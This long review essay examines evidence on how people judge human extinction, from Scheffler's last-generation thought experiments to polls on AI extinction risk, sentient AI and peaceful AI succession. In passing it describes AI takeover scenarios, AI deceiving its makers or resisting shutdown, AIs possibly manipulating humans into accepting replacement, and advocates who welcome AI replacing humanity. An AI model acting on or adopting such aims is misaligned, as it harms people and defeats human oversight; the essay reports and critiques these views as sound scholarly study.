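How people judge adding one person to an existing world is a poor guide to how they judge extinction, because in a world of a million or 10 billion people, humanity continues whether or not that person is added. Someone could be entirely neutral about one more happy person and still be appalled if there were never any more people.

People who rate adding a happy person to the world as good may still not see the loss of trillions of such lives as trillions of times worse than losing one, since they care little whether a happy civilization has 1 billion people or 10 billion. They may care more about how long humanity lasts than how large it is, as Coleman and colleagues found.

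The empty world is closer to human extinction, because the choice is between someone and no one. But the person in it has no ancestors, company or descendants, and ending humanity means losing all three. Participants also judged a gain rather than a loss, and the life they considered was one of perfect bliss rather than the kind they might expect their grandchildren to have.

To measure how much people care about the lives that never happen, researchers would have to ask about infertility itself. They could describe a world in which everyone becomes infertile and the last generation lives comfortably to old age, and vary only how many people would otherwise have been born, how happy they would have been, and how long humanity would have lasted. If the answers hardly changed with the number of people but changed a lot with how long humanity would have lasted, then people would see the end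 of humanity as a greater loss than the lives that never happened.

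## How people would take being the last generation

If everyone became infertile, people would live for decades knowing that humanity was dying out. Besides losing the chance to have children, they might find that much of what they do no longer seems worth doing. Infertility would then harm living people, whether or not it is good to create new ones.

### An asteroid and a world without births

In *The Afterlife*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) uses two imaginary cases to explore how people would take being the last generation. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after one dies, and he doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death.

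In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live out a normal life, but thirty days after your death a giant asteroid destroys the Earth. Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed. Few would shrug it off because they wouldn't be there to see it, or stop to work out whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all suffering. He also expects many of their activities to lose their appeal. A cancer researcher might give up because a cure could be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. Much political activism and most large building projects have the same problem. Scheffler is less sure about novels and historical research, and thinks the pursuit of comfort and pleasure would be least affected.

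People unsurprisingly abandon a goal they can't reach. Scheffler is more interested in the fact that the same researcher will happily work on a cure she doesn't expect to live to see, though the work would be pointless if everyone else were going to die soon after her.

But the asteroid also kills everyone you love who is still alive, and horror at that could account for much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, set in 2021, more than 25 years after the last recorded birth. Everyone in it can live a normal lifespan, so if the prospect still appals us, the early deaths of our loved ones can't be the reason. In the novel, suicides increase and most people sink into apathy, losing interest even in sex and lavishing attention on dolls and pets.

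Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He doesn't insist that they would react exactly as James describes. But he thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendships would probably keep much of their importance.

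### What Scheffler infers

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born, yet Scheffler thinks we would regard it as a catastrophe. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He mainly means that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on those strangers existing, rather than that we try harder to ensure they will.

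Scheffler considers some simpler explanations. People who discover in middle age that humanity is ending may just be suffering from disappointed expectations. He replies that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Young people might also dread an old age with nobody to look after them. Scheffler asks us to suppose that robots could provide the care, and cannot believe that people would then face the end calmly.

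Both replies are predictions, and Scheffler has no data to support them. He uses "we" to mean himself and however many people share his attitudes, and at least initially he excludes anyone who believes in a personal life after death. In a footnote about whether nonhuman successors could take our place, he calls such matters "empirical questions that are extremely difficult to answer". He guesses that these successors might be some consolation but wouldn't seem as good to us as the survival of our own species.

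The conjecture is therefore largely a forecast of what people would feel and do, and surveys could test at least part of it. Scheffler distinguishes it from the claims that activities would actually be less valuable without a human future and that people would be right to care less about them. To show that we tacitly accept these claims too, he imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will continue. Most of us wouldn't consider the drug as good as a real future, which suggests we think the value of our activities depends on whether humanity will actually continue.

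### How much would still seem worthwhile

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt doubt that the loss would be so widespread. Wolf argues that people could still find value in their present lives, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile ones. Frankfurt points out that painting a marvellous picture can satisfy the artist even if nobody will be around to admire it for long.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler defends the conjecture against Frankfurt by imagining him alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, and asking whether he would still write philosophy. People can believe a piece of work is worth doing yet lack the motivation to do it when nobody will read it. But the last generation would have one another as readers for decades, so the island exaggerates their predicament. Some projects might even become more urgent. Altshuler's example is protecting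 the African rhino from humans, which would have a clear end in sight if humanity were dying out.

Even if people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman distinguishes how people would react from how they ought to. He imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, with no photographs allowed. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, and it was always going to melt by morning, so Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to value the work less.

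He argues that most people's careers and hobbies are like this, because they mainly affect people who are already alive. Those who lost a project such as cancer research could take up another that mattered as much. So infertility need not make anyone's life worse overall, although it could still be fitting for people to lament that the world will contain less good than they had thought.

This is a good reply to the claim that life would deserve less enthusiasm, but the forecast could still be right, because people often feel worse than they have reason to. Their despair would be unpleasant even if it were misguided. Timmerman also assumes that society keeps functioning, so his optimism doesn't account for the harm people would suffer if enough of them stopped working.

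### Whether the future matters more to us than the present

In *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, Hiller (2023) disputes the conclusion that we value future generations more than our own. He imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, either kind alone 100, and neither 0. If the apples spoil first, losing them lowers the total value by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100. This does not mean that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because the two losses would be reversed if the oranges spoiled first.

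We already know that we will die, so if we learn that there will be no future generations, we lose the only continuation we had left. That would be a catastrophe even if we cared more about ourselves than about them. For a fairer comparison, Hiller suggests asking whether people would give up all future generations if everyone now alive could live indefinitely. He suspects that many, perhaps most, would accept the trade, but he calls the question empirical and urges philosophers to work on it with social scientists.

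Altshuler raises the related objection that we chose our projects knowing we were mortal, so it is no surprise that mortality doesn't ruin them. The proper comparison would be with immortal beings who suddenly learned that they were going to die, and whose projects might well collapse. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, adds that the Big Bang was a condition for everything we value but doesn't matter more to us than our families, so such a condition need not matter more than the things we value.

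These objections seriously weaken Scheffler's comparison but barely affect the conjecture. Losing the oranges is a disaster for the traveller, however their value compares with that of the apples. Similarly, the last generation could be devastated without caring more about strangers than about their own children.

Hiller's doubts about the novel are more of a problem for the conjecture. Part of the breakdown in James's world comes from people hoarding goods for an old age without younger people to help them, which is ordinary self-interest. In the film, the fighting continues even after a child is born. So readers can find this world believable without believing that people would despair because their activities had lost their point.

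### Stand-ins for a test

Apparently, no published study has tested the afterlife conjecture directly. Several have examined situations that resemble it in some way.

One of these situations is the end of an online game. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed the records of 81,174 players in a trial of the fantasy game *ArcheAge*. The trial lasted about 11 weeks, after which the company deleted every character and all their property. Many players who stayed until the end stopped improving their characters and completing quests on their last day. They also sent more messages and formed more groups, and the tone of the chat stayed slightly positive. In the last two weeks, only 334 players committed what the game classes as murder.

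This looks like apathy about progress without the despair of James's novel, but most of the drop probably came from the players' own departure. Players who had quit earlier, while the game world carried on, also tended to stop improving their characters on their last day. Improving a character is also a poor analogue for cancer research, since it mainly benefits the player.

Organizing an expedition, the game's version of a guild, is closer to the projects Scheffler has in mind because a guild can outlast its founder. It was among the ten activities most prone to drop for players who stayed to the end, but not for those who quit early. This fits the conjecture, but it is only one activity, and the ranking doesn't show how large the difference was. The players also had real lives to go back to. Many probably knew from the start that the company would delete their characters, but they still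 spent weeks building them up.

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) found in two studies that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who didn't. In three further studies, believers resisted the article more when prompted to think about symbolic immortality, the idea that people live on through their works or in others' memories.

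The last of these studies, with 74 participants, comes closest to the infertility scenario. Levesque (2016) reports on the news site PsyPost that the researchers placed the end 50 to 200 years away so that it wouldn't kill participants' friends, children or even grandchildren. Thinking about symbolic immortality still made believers less willing to accept the prediction.

These results suggest that people who hope to live on through others have a stake in humanity's survival. They also fit Scheffler's suspicion that believing in a personal afterlife may make people accept extinction too readily. But the studies measured whether people agreed with an article, and someone can reject a prediction because it is upsetting and still find plenty to live for if it comes true.

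People who already expect the end may not react as a last generation would. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that, in a survey by Billet's team, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. That is the opposite of apathy, but these people may think there is still time to prevent the end, while the last generation in James's novel has given up hope of a cure.

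The American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the rapture would come on 21 May 2011 and the final end of the world on 21 October, according to Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013). In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered a group of his followers who expected the end in May prizes payable before or after that date. The results suggested that their belief was sincere, and changing the sums on offer didn't alter it. Researchers can evidently find people who truly expect the world to end within weeks, but believers who expect God to take them to heaven have little reason to feel that their lives are pointless.

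*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model that parallels the conjecture. In the model, the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient to consume now, whereas having children can at least partly offset the impatience that comes from their own mortality. Universal infertility would presumably remove this offset too. But these results follow from assumptions about what people want, so they don't test whether real people would react this way.

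A direct test could randomly assign people to imagine that humanity either continues or becomes infertile, with care in old age guaranteed in both cases. Participants would rate how worthwhile they would find their work, hobbies, friendships and relief from pain. They could also rate how worthwhile people ought to find these things, which would separate Timmerman's two questions. If Scheffler is right, infertility should lower ratings most for long-term projects and hardly at all for relief from pain.

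Participants might predict their own feelings badly. Johnston expects a systematic gap between how he thinks he would react and how he would react, partly because people like to see themselves in a good light. Scheffler himself mentions findings that people are surprisingly resilient after losing a partner, and the last generation might likewise recover from the news. A survey of predictions would still help to explain how bad people think infertility would be, because they judge it without having lived through it.

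### A harm to people already alive

If the conjecture is even partly right, people have a reason to think extinction by infertility is bad, even apart from early deaths and the interests of the unborn. They want humanity to continue because their own lives would otherwise go worse, which Wolf and Frankfurt call a self-regarding reason. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept this reason, since the harm falls on people who exist.

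It could also have influenced answers in the sterilization condition. A cancer researcher's work can still benefit later generations if a catastrophe sterilizes 80% of people, but it loses most of its purpose if everyone is sterilized. Concern for the living would then give participants another reason to find extinction uniquely bad, besides the fear of an old age without younger people.

Only people who live on and know what is coming can suffer the harm of being the last generation, so in this one respect infertility is worse than killing everyone at once. The harm ends when they die, and it would be slight for anyone who cares little about what happens after their death.

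A slow population decline might barely weaken people's sense of purpose for a long time. Scheffler notes that people aren't troubled by knowing that humanity will eventually end. They seem to need it to last for a long and indefinite period after their own deaths, and Johnston suggests that from a self-regarding point of view a few generations may be enough. If so, people could keep their sense of purpose through centuries of decline, and only the last few generations would test Scheffler's prediction that approaching extinction would weaken it.

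## How people react to the prospect of AI replacing humanity

If AI systems replaced humanity, the last generation would leave something behind, which Scheffler guessed might be some consolation. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI and extinction in recent years, but have rarely tested his guess.

Researchers have mostly asked people whether AI is likely to end humanity and whether this worries them. Neither answer shows whether someone would find replacement bad or wrong, or would let companies take the steps that might lead to it.

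### Likelihood and worry

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

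Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and called it a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether people called AI a top issue.

Saying that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a person who picks the cost of living and health care may still care a good deal about whatever comes third. Some may think extinction is centuries away or that no politician could stop it. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. This could also explain why people gave extinction in general a low priority when Coleman and colleagues had them rank issues. A few of these voters might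 also think that being replaced by AI would be no great loss, but the poll doesn't show how many.

The wording of questions about worry matters too. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked American adults how much they worried in everyday life about AI's negative effects, and an estimated 72% worried little or not at all. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 37% of Americans told YouGov in March 2025 that they were concerned AI could end the human race. People can be concerned about a possibility when a pollster brings it up but not think about it otherwise. In the same poll, twice as many (74%) were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies.

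Surveys of AI researchers have a different problem, which is that one answer can cover very different outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" above 10%. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone could give the same number as one who expects people to live on comfortably without any power. Someone who expects humanity to hand over to AI willingly and then die out would also have to count that as extinction.

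In one version, the researchers estimated the chance that humans would suffer this fate because they could not control advanced AI. A willing handover would presumably not count, since humans would have given up control by choice. The three versions therefore cover different kinds of succession, and none separates peaceful succession from the rest.

### Extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI

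The survey that comes closest to asking Americans how bad these outcomes would be was sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample.

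Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated six risks as reasons not to develop it, from "very good" to "very bad". The table shows the percentage who rated each risk a very good or somewhat good reason. The last two columns compare people who did well on 16 questions about what AI can already do with people who did badly.

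| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High knowledge score | Low knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
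| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The 65% figure comes from an item about AI replacing human decision-making, so it is not the share of Americans who object to AI replacing the human species. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the result by calling "replacement" and "extinction" top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But a person who objects to AI making the decisions in hospitals and governments may be thinking of a world with as many people as today, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to AI succession.

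We can't learn much from the ranking either. Five of the six reasons are within two points of one another, less than the margin of error. It seems odd that the end of humanity is only five points ahead of a transformation of society and values, which might even be for the better. But the percentages count "very good" and "somewhat good" reasons equally, so many people could consider extinction a far stronger reason than the others without changing its rank.

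Respondents also seem to have agreed readily with whatever they read. While 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, 66% called extinction a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have accepted both. We don't know which reason they would have ranked higher.

Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Few of them are likely to welcome human extinction, since people rarely call it good. Some probably thought AI would not cause extinction, and others may have misread the scale and answered "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. Between 22% and 24% of respondents called each of the six risks a bad reason. These figures would probably vary more if people had considered each risk on its merits, so the same group may have rejected arguments against AI in general or misunderstood the question.

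The gap between people with high and low knowledge scores may look large partly because the score also measures how dangerous people think AI already is. Bryson Gillette marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes this has an obvious reason to worry about extinction. Low scorers also called fewer of the benefits good reasons. For solving scientific challenges, 59% did, compared with 69% of high scorers. Part of the gap may come from people who knew or cared little about the subject and chose neutral answers throughout.

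The findings also call for some caution because their sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, wants stricter control of advanced AI. Its summary presents the results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers. The description that respondents read mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", so it was not one-sided. But respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which may have made the risks seem more pressing. The institute encourages independent researchers to run more such surveys.

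### What people would permit

The same survey asked how superhuman AI should be developed, if at all. Of the respondents, 64% wanted to prevent its development, either permanently (30%) or until it is proven safe and controllable (about 34%). Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

These two groups might react differently to a peaceful succession. People who want proof of safety have ruled out an AI takeover, but they haven't said what they would think if humanity chose to make way for a perfectly controllable AI. Such a handover could be "safe" in the sense that nobody gets hurt. The 30% have rejected superhuman AI itself, and so any succession that requires it. But they may have done so because of jobs, the power of technology companies or religious objections, rather than because they mind the end of the species.

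People's answers about policy can also be inconsistent. The survey let respondents support as many approaches to AI development as they liked. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both. To find out what the public would really allow, a survey would have to make people choose one approach.

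Two-thirds of respondents (67%) thought that superhuman AI would be developed, including many who would not permit it. Only 23% thought technological obstacles or the government would prevent it. If AI did gradually replace humanity, a lack of protest might therefore reflect resignation rather than consent.

### Concern for sentient AI and support for banning it

People might object to AI replacing humanity because they think machines don't matter morally. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, has studied this view in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Sentient AI is AI that can have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain.

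In late 2021, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans for the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The results show that moral concern and a wish for control can go together. Going by the institute's description of its method in a later report, the percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion", so they are somewhat higher than the shares of all adults.

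| Statement (2021) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Protect sentient AIs from people who would deliberately cause them pain | 82% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% |
| Ban robot-human hybrids | 65% |
| Ban AI-enhanced humans | 63% |
| Develop welfare standards to protect sentient AIs | 59% |
| Ban the development of AI sentience | 58% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% |
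| Grant legal rights to sentient AIs | 37% |

If 75% of people want respect for sentient AIs and 80% want AIs to be subservient, at least about 55% must want both. The figure is approximate because the people without an opinion may not have been the same for each statement. The statement about subservience mentioned AIs in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of devices like robot vacuum cleaners rather than sentient AIs. Still, people who want AIs to serve humans seem unlikely to readily accept them as humanity's successors.

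Some people may support a ban on sentient AI to protect humans, and others to prevent machines from suffering. Concern for suffering machines less naturally explains why even more people wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. These people seem to dislike any blurring of the line between humans and machines. That matters because humanity might be replaced gradually, with each generation a little more artificial than the last. Some people may consider this gentler than replacement by separate machines because they imagine an unbroken line from parents to children, but in 2021 most Americans with an opinion wanted to ban the technologies that would make it possible.

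Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The 2024 figure comes from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), a study of 1,099 Americans from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

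On Prolific, only 57% supported the ban, even though the researchers had chosen the platform's "Representative Sample" option. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. They were also more liberal, less religious and much more likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% compared with 29%). The demographic factors that Pauketat and colleagues measured did not reliably explain the gap, so adjusting for them statistically would not reliably correct it.

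Much of the research on extinction relies on online panels such as Prolific. If a Prolific study found that 30% of participants accept being replaced by AI, the share in the whole country could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

Respondents to the AIMS survey also imagined a future in which sentient AI is widespread. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed six forecasts by 2,401 Americans from the 2021 and 2023 waves. Respondents predicted, for example, whether people would exploit AIs for their labour, treat them cruelly or campaign for their rights, and their expectations were mixed. All six forecasts concerned how AIs would fare, mainly in their treatment by humans. Respondents did not have to predict whether humans would still be in charge or still exist.

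What people would want a successor to be like also matters. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 767 members of the public and 525 AI researchers rated how much various capacities contribute to whether a being deserves moral consideration. Among the public, 39% said that the capacity for good and bad experiences contributes a great deal, compared with 25% for intelligence. Among AI researchers, 31% said that intelligence contributes nothing at all, compared with 14% of the public.

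So a highly intelligent machine without feelings would matter to some people for its own sake, but a machine with feelings would matter to more. The survey defined moral consideration only as mattering at least somewhat for one's own sake, and not necessarily as much as a human does. People could give a machine this much consideration without wanting machines to replace humanity, just as most people would with dogs.

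### Groups that are more open to digital minds

Effective altruists, who are among the people most likely to have thought about these questions, are divided. A survey of their community asked in two successive years whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. In the second year, 47% disagreed and 22% agreed. The most engaged members were almost evenly split (34% disagreed and 33% agreed), while among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 30% disagreed and 37% agreed.

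Agreement doesn't mean supporting the replacement of humanity. A person might expect that there will eventually be far more digital minds than humans and conclude that most of what is valuable will happen to them, yet still want humans to flourish alongside them. "Expected value" also depends on how likely these minds are, how many there will be and how well they will live. The people most worried about AI risk leaned towards agreement, and they are often the ones trying to prevent AI from killing everyone. The survey shows that many of them also have a high regard for digital minds.

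These respondents belong to a movement and chose to take its survey, so we can't infer public opinion from their answers. No one appears to have asked a representative sample the same question. Americans might disagree more strongly, but many probably wouldn't understand the question.

*Suicidal Compassion*, an opinion essay in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development at least lean towards utilitarianism, and warns that a utilitarian who gives all species equal weight could end up recommending that AIs replace humans. According to the essay, most people would consider it appalling to eliminate humankind. That is surely true if AI kills people, but it is less obvious if AIs replace humans without anyone dying early, and the polls did not test that case.

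### The missing question about peaceful replacement

One large online survey asked participants to choose among 12 possible futures, including one in which AI peacefully replaces humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark ran it in 2017 to accompany his book *Life 3.0*, which describes the 12 futures. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents charts of the first 14,866 responses. Participants also said whether they wanted superintelligence at all and who should be in control if it arrived.

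AI puts an end to humanity in two of the futures that *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes. In "Conquerors", AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a "graceful exit" that makes them see the AIs as "worthy descendants". The humans in this scenario feel as proud of the AIs as parents do of a child who is smarter than they are.

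The survey is a poor guide to how many people would accept such an exit. Anyone could take part, and readers of a popular book about superintelligence are presumably more interested in AI than most people, and perhaps more hopeful about it. Having nearly 15,000 respondents makes the result more precise but doesn't make the sample more representative.

The choice is also hard to interpret. A participant who preferred a future in which humans and AIs live together in plenty might still have found "Descendants" acceptable. Those who chose "Descendants" had read that humans would end up proud of their successors, so their choice doesn't show what they would think if half of humanity objected to being replaced. The description also suggests that the AIs themselves bring about this pride, and some readers may wonder whether it is real affection or the result of manipulation.

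Apparently no representative survey has asked the public about a gradual, peaceful or consensual replacement of humanity by AI. This is the main gap in the evidence on AI succession. When a poll mentions only "extinction" from AI, many respondents probably imagine being killed, as they do with extinction in general, so their answers combine objections to the killing, the loss of control and the end of the species.

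An experiment could separate these objections by randomly assigning a representative sample to one of four stories:

| Story | What happens to humans | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI kills everyone | A flourishing AI civilization |
| Peaceful replacement | People freely choose to have fewer children until nobody is left | A flourishing AI civilization |
| Decline without successors | The same | Nothing that thinks or feels |
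| Coexistence | People have fewer children, but the population settles at a billion | Humans and a flourishing AI civilization |

If people rated peaceful replacement as less bad than decline without successors, that would support Scheffler's guess that successors can be a consolation. The difference between their ratings of takeover and peaceful replacement would show how much of their opposition comes from the killing and coercion. Comparing peaceful replacement with coexistence would show how much people mind the end of humanity when AI flourishes either way. Someone who thinks only total well-being matters should see little difference between the last two outcomes if the AI civilization is large enough, while someone attached to humanity should see a large one.

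Participants would need to rate separately how bad the outcome is, whether anyone has acted wrongly, and whether governments should prevent it. Half could read about "AI systems" and half about "AI descendants", because the word "descendants" may make people favor the successors before they learn anything about them. Researchers could also vary whether the AIs have feelings.

The researchers would also have to check whether participants believed the story. People who have heard for years that AI might deceive its makers may doubt that everyone freely chose to have fewer children and suspect that the AIs talked them into it. They would then be judging a slow takeover, and researchers who didn't account for this would overestimate how many people object to peaceful replacement.

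## What the findings imply about public acceptance of AI succession

Studies of extinction could support opposite predictions about whether the public would accept a peaceful AI succession. Participants weigh death and suffering heavily, so people might accept a succession in which nobody dies early, but they might also reject it, since many call even painless extinction bad. Each prediction needs an assumption that the studies didn't test.

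### The case for acceptance

About four in five people chose the first difference when they compared extinction with near-extinction, so deaths evidently matter a great deal to them. A peaceful succession would do little direct harm, particularly if people chose it. It might also preserve some of what people would regret losing. Participants rated the loss of all human progress among the strongest reasons for calling extinction bad, and AI successors could continue physics, history and music. A historian in Scheffler's last generation could still hope for readers, though a cancer researcher would have no future patients to help.

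The earlier model can include successors. Let *F* again be the loss of the future if nothing follows humanity, and let *s* be the share of that loss that a person thinks the successors make up for. A peaceful succession without direct harm then has a badness of (1 − *s*)*F*. An *s* of 0 means the successors are no better than an empty planet, and an *s* of 1 means they are as good as a human future. Someone who thinks AIs would live better lives than humans would put *s* above 1, and someone who expects them to suffer might put it below 0. If *F* is 40 and *s* is 0.75, a peaceful succession has a badness of 10, compared with 140 on the same invented scale for killing everyone and leaving nothing behind.

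The argument depends on the unproved assumption that people would give successors a high *s*. Participants who regretted the end of human progress were not asked about progress made by machines. Some may care that a theory of quantum gravity is found, no matter who finds it, while others may want our descendants to find it.

### The case against

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. This doesn't predict that a peaceful AI succession, with even less direct harm, would provoke more opposition, because the lost future can stand out more without the outcome being any worse overall.

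Other findings better support the case against succession. Participants tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering, although a painless extinction could still involve killing everyone. They also preferred that humanity last longer rather than have more people alive at a time. An AI successor can't satisfy that preference if it is for humans in particular.

This case also assumes, without proof, that people would not count AIs as humanity's future. A recent poll offers a hint that they would not. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures AI companies would consider a success. Of the respondents, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. People who oppose legal rights for AIs seem unlikely to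 think of them as heirs.

But the poll described futures in which humans are still alive. Respondents may have disliked the thought of living under AI rule, or of losing their work, which 65% opposed. Neither concern would apply if AIs took charge only after the last humans had died. So the poll is decent evidence that Americans don't want to hand over control, but much weaker evidence about what they think should come after humanity.

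### Successors for a doomed humanity

People may also judge successors differently depending on whether humanity could have survived without them. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose humanoid robots as a fallback in case a slow threat, such as a worsening climate or an incurable virus, brings humanity close to extinction. The robots would learn our most important characteristics by imitating us. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time for this, so the fallback would work only if people had kept some robots ready.

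Lavazza and Vilaça regard extinction as a loss. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing outside the Earth has value in itself, life here matters on a cosmic scale, and its extinction might end all value in the universe. They conclude that a humanity facing extinction should try to pass on what is valuable about it to heirs that are at least conscious or rational. They add that even robots without consciousness could preserve human knowledge and skills for any extraterrestrials who arrived later.

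In the model, creating successors is much easier to accept if humanity is doomed than if it could survive. If humanity is doomed, the alternative is no future at all, so creating successors improves the outcome by *sF*. If humanity could survive, successors would replace a human future, which makes the outcome worse by (1 − *s*)*F*. The table shows both comparisons for someone with an *F* of 40, leaving out direct harm.

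| Value of successors (*s*) | Humanity is doomed: successors instead of nothing | Humanity could survive: successors instead of humans |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 10 worse | 50 worse |
| 0 | No difference | 40 worse |
| 0.5 | 20 better | 20 worse |
| 1 | 40 better | No difference |
| 1.25 | 50 better | 10 better |

Anyone with an *s* between 0 and 1 would welcome AI successors if humanity were going to die out anyway, but would regret them if they took the place of a human future. I suspect that many people are in this range, and pollsters could check by asking about both situations. If they asked only about the first, they could find broad support without learning whether people would give up a human future.

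### People who welcome replacement

Someone who prefers AI to a humanity that could survive has to put *s* above 1, as Shiller does when he argues that artificial beings would live better lives. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Samuel describes meeting several people with this view at the Worthy Successor symposium. The symposium's organizer, Dan Faggella, compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have forms of experience and value that we can't imagine.

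Most people would not think a being's pain mattered less because it had an unusual body, and it is hard to explain why its happiness should matter less either. But Faggella's argument depends on AIs having experiences at all. Even if they do, Faggella has to show that their greater value would be a reason for humans to disappear, when the two might be able to coexist.

A researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel a different reason for not minding if humans die out. AIs learn from human text, he said, so in some sense the human spirit will live on. At most, this shows that AI successors would preserve some of that spirit. Libraries also preserve much of it, and few people would consider them an adequate replacement for humans.

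Others at the symposium hoped that humans would merge with machines. One biologist expected only a select group to make the transition, which would not be a peaceful succession for everyone else. Some people who expect AI to take charge don't welcome it. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says that he would not prefer permanent disempowerment but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. His view resembles the resignation that researchers may misread as consent in polls.

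Samuel herself answers that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". She doesn't think humans must stay as they are, and she finds a humanism built on fixed human traits inadequate for deciding how we should change. Her claim that the average person would find the group's answers repugnant is plausible, but she offers no survey to support it.

### What the critics dispute

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler argues that Lavazza and Vilaça may be too quick to accept extinction, since the effort of preparing successors might be better used to prevent it. He accepts that a backup plan is reasonable because prevention could fail, but he doubts that it would help against a rogue superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop one. Erler replies that AIs capable of this should also be able to save humanity, in which case we would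 not need successors.

Erler's more important objection concerns consciousness. Suppose you could live much longer, but only as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. Erler thinks few of us would want this, and he doubts that a world of brilliant but unconscious AIs would have much value either. Lavazza and Vilaça's extraterrestrials could read the novel, but its value would then depend on their arrival.

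Erler finds the case for conscious successors much stronger. He also describes a "benign" extinction in which the species disappears but its members survive by becoming posthuman. Gradual replacement wouldn't let anyone survive this way.

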